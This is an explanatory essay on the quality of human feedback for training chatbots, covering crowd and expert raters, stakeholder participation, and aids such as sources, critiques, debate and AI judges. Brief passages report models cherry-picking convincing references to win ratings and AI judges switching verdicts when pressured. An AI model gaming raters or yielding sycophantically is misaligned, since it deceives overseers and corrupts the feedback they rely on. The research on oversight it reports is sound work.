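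Suppose 100 people compare two answers about a drug interaction. Twenty know the subject, and 16 of them choose A. The other 80 judge by length, and 48 of them choose B. B wins by 52 votes to 48. If three-quarters of those 80 choose "I can't tell" instead, and the rest split in the same proportion, A wins by 24 votes to 16.

That assumes the right people abstain. As Krosnick and Alwin warned, some people will abstain just to save effort, and pay can encourage this. Imagine that a gold question pays $1 for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and 60 cents for "I can't tell". Someone with a 50% chance of being right would do better on average by abstaining, as the developer intended. But so would someone who could raise that chance to 75% by doing some reading, if they'd want 20 cents for the effort, because answering would then be worth only 55 cents to them. If abstaining paid 52 cents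 instead, the first person should still abstain and the second should read and answer, but a developer usually won't know these numbers. An "I can't tell" option also doesn't help with raters who are confidently wrong.

### Feedback from unpaid users

Developers can't use gold questions or repeated pairs to check chatbot users who choose between two answers during a conversation. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one of which is known to be better. A user who picks the better model's answers about half the time is probably clicking at random.

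Their attentiveness formula implies that if the better model wins 74% of comparisons among attentive people, a fully attentive user picks it in about 37 comparisons out of 50, a half-attentive user in 31, and a careless user in 25. A careless user would pick it at least 31 times by luck about 6% of the time. A user who has judged only five pairs would be much harder to classify.

Users' choices alone can't reveal μ, for the same reason that votes on a ranking site don't show how many voters were careless. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. An algorithm then estimates how attentiveness varies across users and how attentive each one is likely to be.

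They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. They used the more attentive 80% of users to train a chatbot, and compared its answers with those of the original model. These are its win rates when the simulated users judged answers from different pairs of models:

| μ | Trained on all users | Trained on users who seemed attentive | Trained on users who really were attentive |
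|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models were equally good, the method couldn't distinguish careful users from careless ones, and filtering didn't help. A very large quality gap between the models makes careless users easy to spot, but Cai and Li warn that it can also make the comparisons less useful for training. Removing too many users may also leave too little data. The best cutoff depended on how many users were careless.

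The simulated users were careless in the way the method assumes. When they paid attention, they all followed the same reward model, so none had tastes of their own. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and so would one who asks only questions that both models answer well. Cai and Li suggest grouping questions by topic to deal with the second problem. If the better model also tends to write longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one without reading would look very attentive.

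## Do people with experience or a personal stake judge better?

Paying raters and checking their work won't give them knowledge they lack, so a developer may do better to recruit people who already have it. Projects that try this often say they involve "stakeholders", but that word covers people who can contribute very different things. Suppose a hospital wants ratings of a chatbot that advises people with diabetes. A specialist doctor knows the medicine. Someone who has had diabetes for twenty years knows which advice is impossible to follow in situations such as a wedding. A patient diagnosed last week knows neither, but will soon have to rely on the chatbot.

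In the effort model, training and experience raise q, the chance of judging well. Having to rely on the chatbot raises b, the value of a good judgment to the rater. This reliance also gives the new patient standing, a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on judging accurately. One person can have training, experience, a personal stake and standing at once, so it is often hard to tell why a group of stakeholders answers differently from a crowd.

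### What trained experts notice

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared three experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. In one set of 50 conversations, the raters scored how much the helper dismissed the other person's feelings, validated them, or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median score marked the helper as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts contradicted each other in this way.

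A typical conversation had three crowdworkers. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of making this mistake, at least one would make it about 49% of the time, so the 48% doesn't mean that half the crowdworkers were wrong.

One helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this brushed the person's trouble aside as something everyone goes through. One of the four crowdworkers agreed, while the other three saw validation, understanding or encouragement to say more.

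Across 21 questions from four scoring schemes, median agreement was 0.58 among the experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd, where 1 is perfect. (Kumar and colleagues give 0.20 for the second figure in their discussion, but the values they list for each question have a median of 0.33.) Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, so much of their error came from rating too high. Neither averaging several crowdworkers nor an hour of training, which one group received, closed the gap. Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained people give helpers credit for meaning well. That would also fit Chi and colleagues' finding that ordinary raters often don't notice when a chatbot endorses a user's side of a quarrel.

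For nine of the questions, the people who had asked for support also gave ratings. The crowd agreed with them more closely than the experts did on six of the nine, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. If a comforting reply is meant to make someone feel understood, the person who received it seems a better judge than an expert reading it later.

Kumar and colleagues warn that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have given generous scores out of politeness. Their statistic counts a difference in generosity as disagreement, so an expert who ranked the replies exactly as the support-seekers did but scored them more strictly would get a lower agreement score. The result is still a problem for anyone who treats the experts' scores as the right answers.

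Crowds can also do reasonably well on sensitive material. In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017), two experts relabelled 1,585 tweets on which crowdworkers had disagreed. The experts agreed with each other on about 1,040 of them, or two-thirds, and the crowd's pooled label matched theirs on 84% of those. The match was probably better on easier tweets, where the crowd had not been divided.

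### Finding people who really are experts

Crowdwork platforms let researchers recruit people by the skills they say they have. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) used a language task to test how well this works. Each participant read 48 Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, one specific person, or anyone of a certain kind, as in "any expert worth their salt".

| Group | People | Accuracy |
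|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who said they had expertise | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The crowdworkers were native English speakers, unlike the students. Hartmann suspects that the platform's "English language" skill category didn't make people think of linguistics. The students' lead over the crowdworkers is suggestive at best, because with only seven students it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, and all seven may have tried harder for a researcher at their own university.

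Testing people seems to identify good raters better than asking them about themselves. Hartmann dropped participants who did badly on comments that required looking up the original discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. Of the 20 people left, 18 were crowdworkers, and the group averaged 78.5% accuracy. This figure is somewhat inflated because Hartmann chose them by their scores on the same task. A fair test would have them judge new comments.

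Researchers can also recruit people whose training they know. For *Vax-Culture* (2023), a collection of 6,373 labelled tweets about vaccines, researchers hired journalism and communication students. The researchers concluded that one trained annotator produced much richer and more accurate data than crowdworkers could.

### When experts disagree

Expertise helps less when the question is a matter of taste. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) showed 73 software engineers pairs of short programs that solved the same problem in different styles. To qualify, the engineers had to score eight out of eight on a test of whether they could spot such differences. Each of the 2,944 pairs received ratings from three engineers on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B).

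Two engineers judging the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for people picking numbers at random. The engineers differed by 1.93 on how many comments a program should contain. For example, two programs calculated Fibonacci numbers, one with few comments and the other with many, and one engineer gave the pair a 5 while the other two gave it a 1.

These engineers weren't necessarily answering at random. A group split evenly between people who love comments and people who hate them would differ by 2.5 points on average, even if each person's answers stayed the same from week to week. Mokhova and colleagues chose differences in style that didn't stop a program from working, so technical knowledge was of little help in deciding which program was better. A developer who asked one engineer about each pair would get an expert opinion on which program had more comments,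 but the judgment of which was better would reflect only that engineer's taste.

### What specialists cost

AI companies increasingly hire specialists, who can cost ten times as much as ordinary raters. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports specialist rates reaching $150 an hour or more, while the American data workers in the union survey earned a median of $15 an hour.

Whether the specialist is worth the money depends on how often the ordinary raters are right. Suppose a specialist is right 95% of the time and everyone works at the same speed. If ten ordinary raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 98% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss, so they beat the specialist for the same money. If each is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time, and the specialist is much better value. Hiring more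 ordinary raters won't help if the same invented statistic fools them all.

Specialists, like the pharmacist in the effort model, may still need checks or a bonus. According to Bianet, even highly qualified workers in this business are easily replaced and have little security.

### Reading a hand gesture in Chicago

Some knowledge comes from living in a place. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared how two pairs of raters labelled 1,851 tweets with pictures, posted by young people in Chicago with ties to gangs. The researchers wanted software that could warn outreach workers of possible violence. The first pair were African American Chicagoans who knew the area, its slang and its gangs. One was a community member, and the other was an outreach worker at the local violence-prevention organisation that found them both. The second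 pair were graduate students in social work who had learned about local gang rivalries, spent a week observing Twitter users, and practised on 100 posts.

The table gives the percentage of tweets to which each person applied each label:

| Rater | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Student 2 | 4.8 | 15.3 | 17.2 |
| Local expert 1 | 13.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
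| Local expert 2 | 20.3 | 11.8 | 12.3 |

The locals saw aggression several times as often as the students. In about 95% of the disagreements about aggression, the locals saw it and the students didn't. Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The locals could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows loyalty to the gang, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults it. The students didn't treat hand gestures as a sign of aggression at all, so hiring more students would not have revealed the problem.

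Local knowledge also changed other labels. One local recognised a handmade card as the kind that prisoners send home, and labelled the picture as loss. Both locals recognised the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. When the groups disagreed about substance use in a picture containing a joint, the students had nearly always applied the label, so the locals were not simply applying more labels than the students.

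Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, ruled out ordinary crowdwork for these tweets because of the local context and the risk to the young people's privacy. Their own computer scientists were puzzled by photographs of people holding handguns by the ammunition clip, until they learned that a long clip was a status symbol and people were showing it off.

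Four people are too few to show how Chicagoans and social workers differ in general. The locals disagreed with each other on 13% of the tweets and admitted mislabeling some by accident, perhaps because they worked quickly, so a personal connection to the subject evidently didn't always make them careful. Patton and colleagues compared the labels with each other and not with later violence, so we can't tell whose warnings were more accurate.

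### How a stake can change the answer

Another reason the locals saw more aggression, Patton and colleagues suggest, is that someone they know could die if they miss a threat, while nothing happens to a student who misses one. The students may also have been reluctant to label young Black people as aggressive.

A stake can therefore change how much evidence a person wants before answering, as well as how hard they try. Let p be the chance that a post is a real threat, M the cost of missing a threat, and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the post makes sense when

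p > F/(F + M).

If missing a threat is as bad as flagging a harmless post, a rater should flag posts that are more than 50% likely to be threats. If missing a threat is nine times as bad, the cutoff falls to 10%. A student using the first cutoff and a local using the second would disagree about a post that both thought was 20% likely to be a threat, even though neither had misread it.

The young people who wrote the tweets also have a stake, but theirs is in avoiding false alarms. Patton and colleagues describe a case in New York in which misread gestures on Facebook contributed to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime. Someone who fears arrest might consider a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed threat, and would then label a tweet a threat only if they were more than 90% sure. Asking the people affected gives no single answer, because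 they include both neighbours who fear a shooting and teenagers who fear the police.

A developer could separate knowledge from stake by asking raters how likely a post is to be a threat and deciding separately how cautious the software should be. The locals' knowledge would then improve the estimate, and everyone affected could debate the cutoff.

Self-interest is a more obvious problem when raters stand to gain from one answer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes moral preferences, which people intend to be impartial, from preferences about their own benefit. Ordinary people choosing between two imaginary kidney patients have nothing to gain from either choice. A real patient on the waiting list might sincerely believe that waiting time should count for more, and would also move up the queue if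 it did. The patient's vote alone doesn't show which reason is behind it.

### Letting people write the rules

A developer can include several groups whose interests conflict, instead of trying to keep self-interest out. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers collect spare food and deliver it to organisations that need it. Someone has to decide where each donation goes. The nearest organisation is easiest for the driver, but may need the food less than one across town.

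Over a year, the researchers worked with food donors, volunteer drivers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Each participant built a small model of how they thought donations should be shared. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings by giving recipients points based on their place in each one.

Suppose there are three possible recipients, and a first place is worth two points, a second place one, and a third place nothing:

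| Whose model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Nearby pantry | School | Distant shelter |
| Recipient | Distant shelter | School | Nearby pantry |
| Donor | Distant shelter | School | Nearby pantry |
| Staff member | School | Nearby pantry | Distant shelter |

The school wins with five points, although only one model ranked it first. The shelter gets four and the pantry three. The rule favors options that most people can accept.

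When Lee and colleagues tested the finished system on past donations, it distributed food more equally than the charity's human dispatchers had and was no less efficient. Participants trusted it and thought it was fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how managers made decisions. The study offers better evidence than most participation projects because the researchers measured what the rules would do as well as whether people liked them. But a test on old data can't show how drivers would react to longer trips, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed.

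A system meant to be fair can also fail if its designers leave out the people it affects. Lee and colleagues give the example of software that Boston commissioned to set school start times. Its designers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to families, and the city dropped the plan after protests.

Participants can help write the rules that a chatbot should follow. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) ran eight online discussion groups for Google DeepMind with 44 Americans. Each group consisted of women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian participants. The participants, who received $150 each, first scored sample chatbot conversations on their own, then discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator and scored each one again. The researchers turned their comments into 38 rules.

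In one sample, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot says the user probably qualifies, then takes this back because the user has worked as a software engineer for five years and is "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants objected that the chatbot was jumping to conclusions and might discourage someone from applying. Their objections became rules against making assumptions about users.

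Bergman and colleagues sorted these rules into categories and did the same with published rules for three companies' chatbots. These are some of the results, as percentages of each set:

| Type of rule | Claude (Anthropic) | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 (Meta) | Discussion groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid causing harm | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 10.6 |
| Be impartial | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| Be helpful | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 19.1 |
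| Be humble about what it knows | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Defer to humanity's interests | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The participants put much more weight on impartiality than the developers' rules do. But most of the samples they discussed were about stereotypes and prejudice, which tend to prompt rules about impartiality. They saw no examples of a chatbot seeking power, so the absence of rules about that is weak evidence of their views. The study also had no discussion groups from the general public, who might differ from the companies in the same way these communities do. Bergman and colleagues compared only the rules, not chatbots that followed them, so the study doesn't show whether the new rules would have served these users better.

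Newer projects combine experience with professional knowledge. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members and healthcare practitioners decided together what a test of health chatbots should measure, then helped judge the answers. Including both groups makes sense if community members can say which questions people really ask and practitioners can spot dangerous advice.

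### Who gets to take part

Involving the people affected means deciding who they are, and there is no agreed way to do that. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes a field whose projects differ widely and lack a shared set of principles. The organisers' choice of participants can determine the result. In the food example, inviting three more drivers who vote like the first would change the outcome, giving the pantry nine points and the school eight.

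Preference studies can end up asking the wrong people. For example, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked crowdworkers to choose between policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The policies ranked patients by age and time spent waiting. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and compared the policies by outcomes such as the years of life saved and the survival rate in each age group.

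Johnston and colleagues mainly wanted to test a method of choosing questions, and they acknowledge that healthcare stakeholders would have been more suitable participants. Of the 193 people in the final sample, 49% said they worked in healthcare, and the researchers say the rest may have lacked the knowledge to give meaningful answers. That percentage is surprisingly high for a general crowd, and Hartmann's results are a reason to be wary of self-reported occupations.

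Age is a separate problem. About 78% of the participants were under 40 and only 6% were 50 or over, although older people were much more likely to need a critical-care bed. Replacing the crowd with doctors would add medical knowledge but still leave out most of the patients whose lives depended on the policy.

The people most affected can also be the hardest to reach. Blandfort and colleagues report that their social workers asked the young Chicagoans for consent to use their tweets and got no reply. The local experts knew that community well, but they couldn't consent for the people in it. Someone who works in violence prevention may also see a threatening post differently from the person who wrote it.

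People who volunteer may not be typical. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users have had a bad experience with it, and they are four times as likely as other users to volunteer for a discussion group. Half the volunteers will then have had a bad experience. They may be the right people to ask what went wrong, but a developer who used the group to estimate how many users have had a bad experience would get 50% instead of 20%.

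Participating also takes people's time, often for a company's benefit. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) warns that such projects can become exploitative without pay or a lasting relationship, and recommends discussion aimed at decisions everyone can reasonably accept. Pay makes it easier for poorer people to join, but can also attract people who claim an experience they haven't had.

### Whose view of an illness should count?

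Health economists compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year of illness usually falls somewhere between. Patients with a long-term illness tend to give a year with it a higher value than healthy people do when asked to imagine having it.

Suppose the public values a year on kidney dialysis at 0.4 and dialysis patients value it at 0.6. One treatment gives patients ten years in full health instead of ten years on dialysis. Another gives them ten extra years on dialysis.

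| Treatment | QALYs gained, using the public's value | QALYs gained, using the patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years in full health instead of on dialysis | 6 | 4 |
| Ten extra years on dialysis | 4 | 6 |

The choice of raters reverses the ranking. When patients rate life on dialysis as fairly good, their ratings strengthen the case for keeping people on dialysis alive but weaken the case for curing them.

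The argument for using patients' values is that they know what the illness is like. Healthy people tend to imagine the shock of becoming ill and forget that much of life would go on as before. The argument for using the general public's values instead is that taxpayers fund public health services and any of them might fall ill, so they have a claim to decide what the money buys. They are also less likely than patients to favour one particular illness. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, normally uses the general public's values.

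Better information might not settle whether to trust patients' or healthy people's ratings of life with an illness. Patients may rate their lives highly because they have found new things to enjoy, which seems a good reason to trust them. But they may also have lowered their expectations or forgotten how it felt to be well, in which case they might change their ratings if they recovered, just as healthy people might change theirs if they fell ill. If a good judgment is one that a person would stand by when properly informed, both groups' judgments could fall short, and neither group can have the other's experience just by reading about it.

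Averaging the patients' and the public's values would put a year on dialysis at 0.5 and make the two treatments equally good, at 5 QALYs each. But this gives a small group of patients as much say as the whole public, and that weighting needs to be justified like any other.

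## Does giving raters context, time or assistance improve their judgments?

Raters can read what a drug does or how old the user is, but reading can't give them the experience of living with diabetes for twenty years. Developers can supply information in many forms, from one line about the user to a debate between two AI models. In the best experiment so far, raters became more accurate when they saw evidence that they had to weigh for themselves. When they also saw a verdict, they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

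### Context about the user

Raters who see only a question have to guess what a good answer would be. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking a chatbot "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people, but not someone with high blood pressure.

We can call that answer A and compare it with answer B, which warns about blood pressure. If 70% of the people who ask are healthy and A suits them best, careful raters who picture a typical user will all choose A, and the other 30% of users will get the wrong advice. If raters know whether each user has high blood pressure, they will choose B for those 30%. But the reward model must also be given that fact. Without it, A wins 70% of the comparisons in the training data, so the reward model scores A 0.85 points higher and the chatbot still gives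 A to everyone.

Vague questions are common in the datasets used to test chatbots. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3,580 questions from five of these datasets, and it labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as matters of opinion and 18% as missing essential information. Three AI models all labelled 1,881 of the questions as needing more context. For these, the models invented follow-up questions and answers about the user, such as whether they had hypertension.

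Raters from Prolific then compared answers from three pairs of chatbots, with 100 questions per pair and three raters per question. Some raters saw the question without any context. Others also saw the context, with either the original answers or new answers the chatbots wrote for that context. The table gives the percentage of questions on which most raters preferred each chatbot, and the remaining questions were ties.

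| Chatbots compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 and 49 | 41 and 51 | 53 and 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59 and 38 | 46 and 36 | 56 and 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 and 54 | 37 and 50 | 49 and 34 |

When only the human raters saw the context, the same chatbot stayed ahead in all three pairs. When the chatbots had also used it, two of the three rankings reversed, perhaps only because GPT-4o and Gemma were better at adapting their answers. AI judges were more sensitive to the context. They changed their favourite in all three pairs when only they saw it, though Claude and Llama had been almost level before.

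Context also raised agreement among the human raters, from 66%–71% to 71%–76%. The increases ranged from 3 to 9 percentage points, but only one of the six was statistically significant. The researchers measured agreement as the share of votes that matched the majority, which is high even when votes are random. Three people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will average 75%, or about 65% if each also declares a tie a fifth of the time.

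Raters who saw the context also had to check whether each answer fitted every detail about the user before they chose, so the higher agreement may have come from the checklist making them read more carefully rather than from the context itself. These raters mentioned surface features such as style and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often in their written reasons, but either the context or the checklist could explain that difference.

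The users in this study were imaginary. Real details, such as the summaries of past chats that some OpenAI contractors see, should give raters a better idea of what a user needs, but users lose some privacy when these details are shared.

### Sources and time

A rater who knows who is asking may still not know whether an answer is true. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model designed to make this easier to judge by searching the web and quoting passages in support of its answers. Most of the contractors who rated the model had a university degree, and all went through a paid trial lasting a few hours. They worked from a video and a detailed instruction document. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than by the task, so reading slowly didn't reduce their pay.

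The full procedure had several steps:

1. Read the question and flag it if it made no sense.
2. Read the first answer and rate how trustworthy its sources were.
3. Mark how well the sources supported each claim, and whether the claim was relevant.
4. Do the same for the second answer.
5. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, usefulness and coherence, then give an overall verdict.

A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the full set of roughly 21,500 took about 3,600 hours. For most of the project, raters only had to give an overall verdict in nine out of ten comparisons, and OpenAI used only that verdict for training.

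OpenAI asked raters whether each claim had support from a reliable source or was common knowledge, not whether it was true. In the effort model, this raises q, the chance of judging well, for people who don't know the subject, because they can check a quotation without being experts. But a claim can have a source and still be false, as when one of the model's answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing".

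WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, who had no quoted sources to check. But the tasks differed, and no group rated WebGPT's answers without the sources, so we can't tell from this project how much the sources or the ten minutes helped.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative test, run at Google DeepMind. Raters recruited through Prolific checked whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web for evidence on each sentence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

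Without help, raters got 69.3% of these sentences right. Those who saw only the search results and quotations got 73.3% right, the only significant improvement. The quotations raised accuracy when the assistant's hidden verdict was correct and did not lower accuracy when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict got 84% to 86% right when the assistant was correct, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained little overall.

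In a later round with the same pool of people, showing quotations no longer made a clear difference. Unaided raters got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% at the start. Showing raters everything, including the assistant's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement in unaided raters to practice. Spending more time on each sentence may also have helped, since raters averaged 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 across the groups in the later one. People who were bad at the task may also have stopped signing up. An experiment that randomly gave some raters longer would separate the effect of time from the other two.

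### Critiques and debates

Quotations help raters check a claim they already doubt. A critique can point to a problem they hadn't noticed, which is useful because confirming a problem, such as a bug in a program, is easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that raters found more flaws in answers when they could read an AI model's critiques. Most of the flaws they reported with this help came directly from the critiques.

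AI critics can also be wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's contractors hid subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then ranked AI-written critiques of the code. Longer critiques tended to cover more of the problems but were also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the critic alone.

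In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Supporters hope that exposing a false claim will be easier than defending one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The judges gave an initial answer, could question the debaters over three rounds, and then gave a final answer. In other sessions, they talked to a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

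A larger project followed in 2026. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. These are the percentages of judges' answers that were correct:

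| Study | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| | Single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate helped in both studies, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, the true figure after a debate could be 50%. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that what people learn in a debate helps them answer related questions.

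The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because it is wrong half the time and few developers would use such an adviser. The detailed results from Rahman and colleagues imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. At those rates, judges would have been right more often with an adviser that was correct more than about 70% of the time than they were with debate. Debate is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell how reliable the adviser is.

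The value of debate may depend on what the debaters know. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that debate worked when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but gave mixed results otherwise. Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing arguments about each sentence, and accuracy didn't improve. But each side argued only once, so neither could point out the other's mistakes.

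### Suggestions that raters adopt

When a question has no correct answer, raters can't check an AI model's suggestion against the facts. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, examined how people respond to such suggestions. 410 crowdworkers read excerpts from community conversations and chose labels for the topics each speaker discussed. In the main experiment, the excerpts concerned COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, and the 20 labels included mistrust of vaccines and the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

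Working without assistance, the crowd chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. This rose to 81–87% when people could see GPT-4's picks, depending on how the page displayed them. People still followed the suggestions in the version of the page that said they came from AI.

Laziness doesn't seem to be the reason. People given suggestions took at least as long as people without them, although they spent part of that time on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also failed about as many comprehension questions, and they felt more confident in their answers.

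The suggestions may have improved some labels by reminding people of suitable ones they would otherwise have missed, but the experiment had no independent standard to test this. Either way, the suggestions changed what a reader would conclude about the community. The crowd labeled 4 of the 200 excerpts as showing that people based their vaccine decisions on data when it worked without suggestions, and 19 when it had them.

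A developer who shows raters the answer an AI model rates highest should expect something similar, although choosing labels isn't the same as choosing between two answers. If five raters all follow the same suggestion, they will agree with each other, but their agreement will add very little to what the developer already knew from the model.

### Discussion among raters

Raters can also learn from each other. Political scientists use a method for this called a deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them a balanced briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group that doesn't take part shows how much opinions would have changed anyway.

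In one such event in 2019, America in One Room, more than 500 voters spent a weekend discussing subjects such as immigration and health care. Many moved towards the political centre, and a year later the participants still differed from the control group in how they voted. That suggests a lasting effect, though it doesn't show that they kept all their new opinions. Meta has used the same method to ask people in several countries how chatbots should behave. Such forums can guide a developer's general rules, but they are too slow and expensive for judging thousands of pairs of answers.

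Small groups of raters could discuss only the difficult pairs. Discussion greatly raised agreement among the researchers in OpenAI's summarising project, but agreement can rise without the majority verdict becoming more accurate. If five raters are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be right 68% of the time and any two raters will agree 52% of the time. If the minority then always gives way to the majority, agreement rises to 100%, but the majority verdict is still right 68% of the time.

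Discussion can lead judges away from a correct answer. Carro and colleagues had panels of judges, many of them AI models, discuss a debate. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. Of the group methods they tried with human judges, a weighted vote was the most accurate, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Developers may therefore do better to combine separate judgments than to ask raters for a consensus.

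### AI judges in place of raters

If raters tend to copy an AI model's verdict, a developer might as well use the model alone. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether replacing human raters with a model is justified. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test then compares the model with each person in turn to see which better matches the other people's labels. The model passes if it does about as well as the people it would replace, with some allowance made because it is cheaper.

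On nine of the ten datasets, at least one AI model passed. But with six models and four ways of prompting them, there were many chances for one to pass by luck. A developer who tries that many combinations should retest the winner on new examples.

Human labels used to test a model also need to come from people who haven't seen its answers. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 0.47, where 1 is perfect, against labels from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. Crowdworkers who secretly consult a chatbot could inflate a model's score in the same way.

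Even a fair test measures how well the model matches other people, so a model can pass if it favors long answers as the crowd does, and can fail because it catches a mistake everyone else missed. Differences in taste also cause a problem. If 60% of people prefer the long reply about necklaces, a model that always picks it will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will match each other only 52% of the time. The model therefore scores higher than a person, even though it never picks the reply the other 40% prefer. Calderon and colleagues suggest changes to the test for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter.

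AI judges can also be easily persuaded to change their choice. Wu, who ran the experiment with swapped replies, had 15 AI models choose between two chatbot replies and explain why. When Wu calmly told them they had chosen the other reply, nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the claim 4% to 33% of the time. Wu then acknowledged each model's real choice but said the other reply was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results in this condition, the median switch rate was 91%.

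Changing a judgment about a close pair can be reasonable, but Wu gave the models no argument for doing so. Most were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may change their answers less often. Wu also didn't put the human participants under the same pressure, so the result doesn't show that people are harder to sway. In ordinary use, a developer can avoid the problem by recording a model's first choice without challenging it.

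A developer can also use AI for most judgments and give people only the items on which the AI is unsure. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and the raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6%. The model judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of matching verdicts was treated as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

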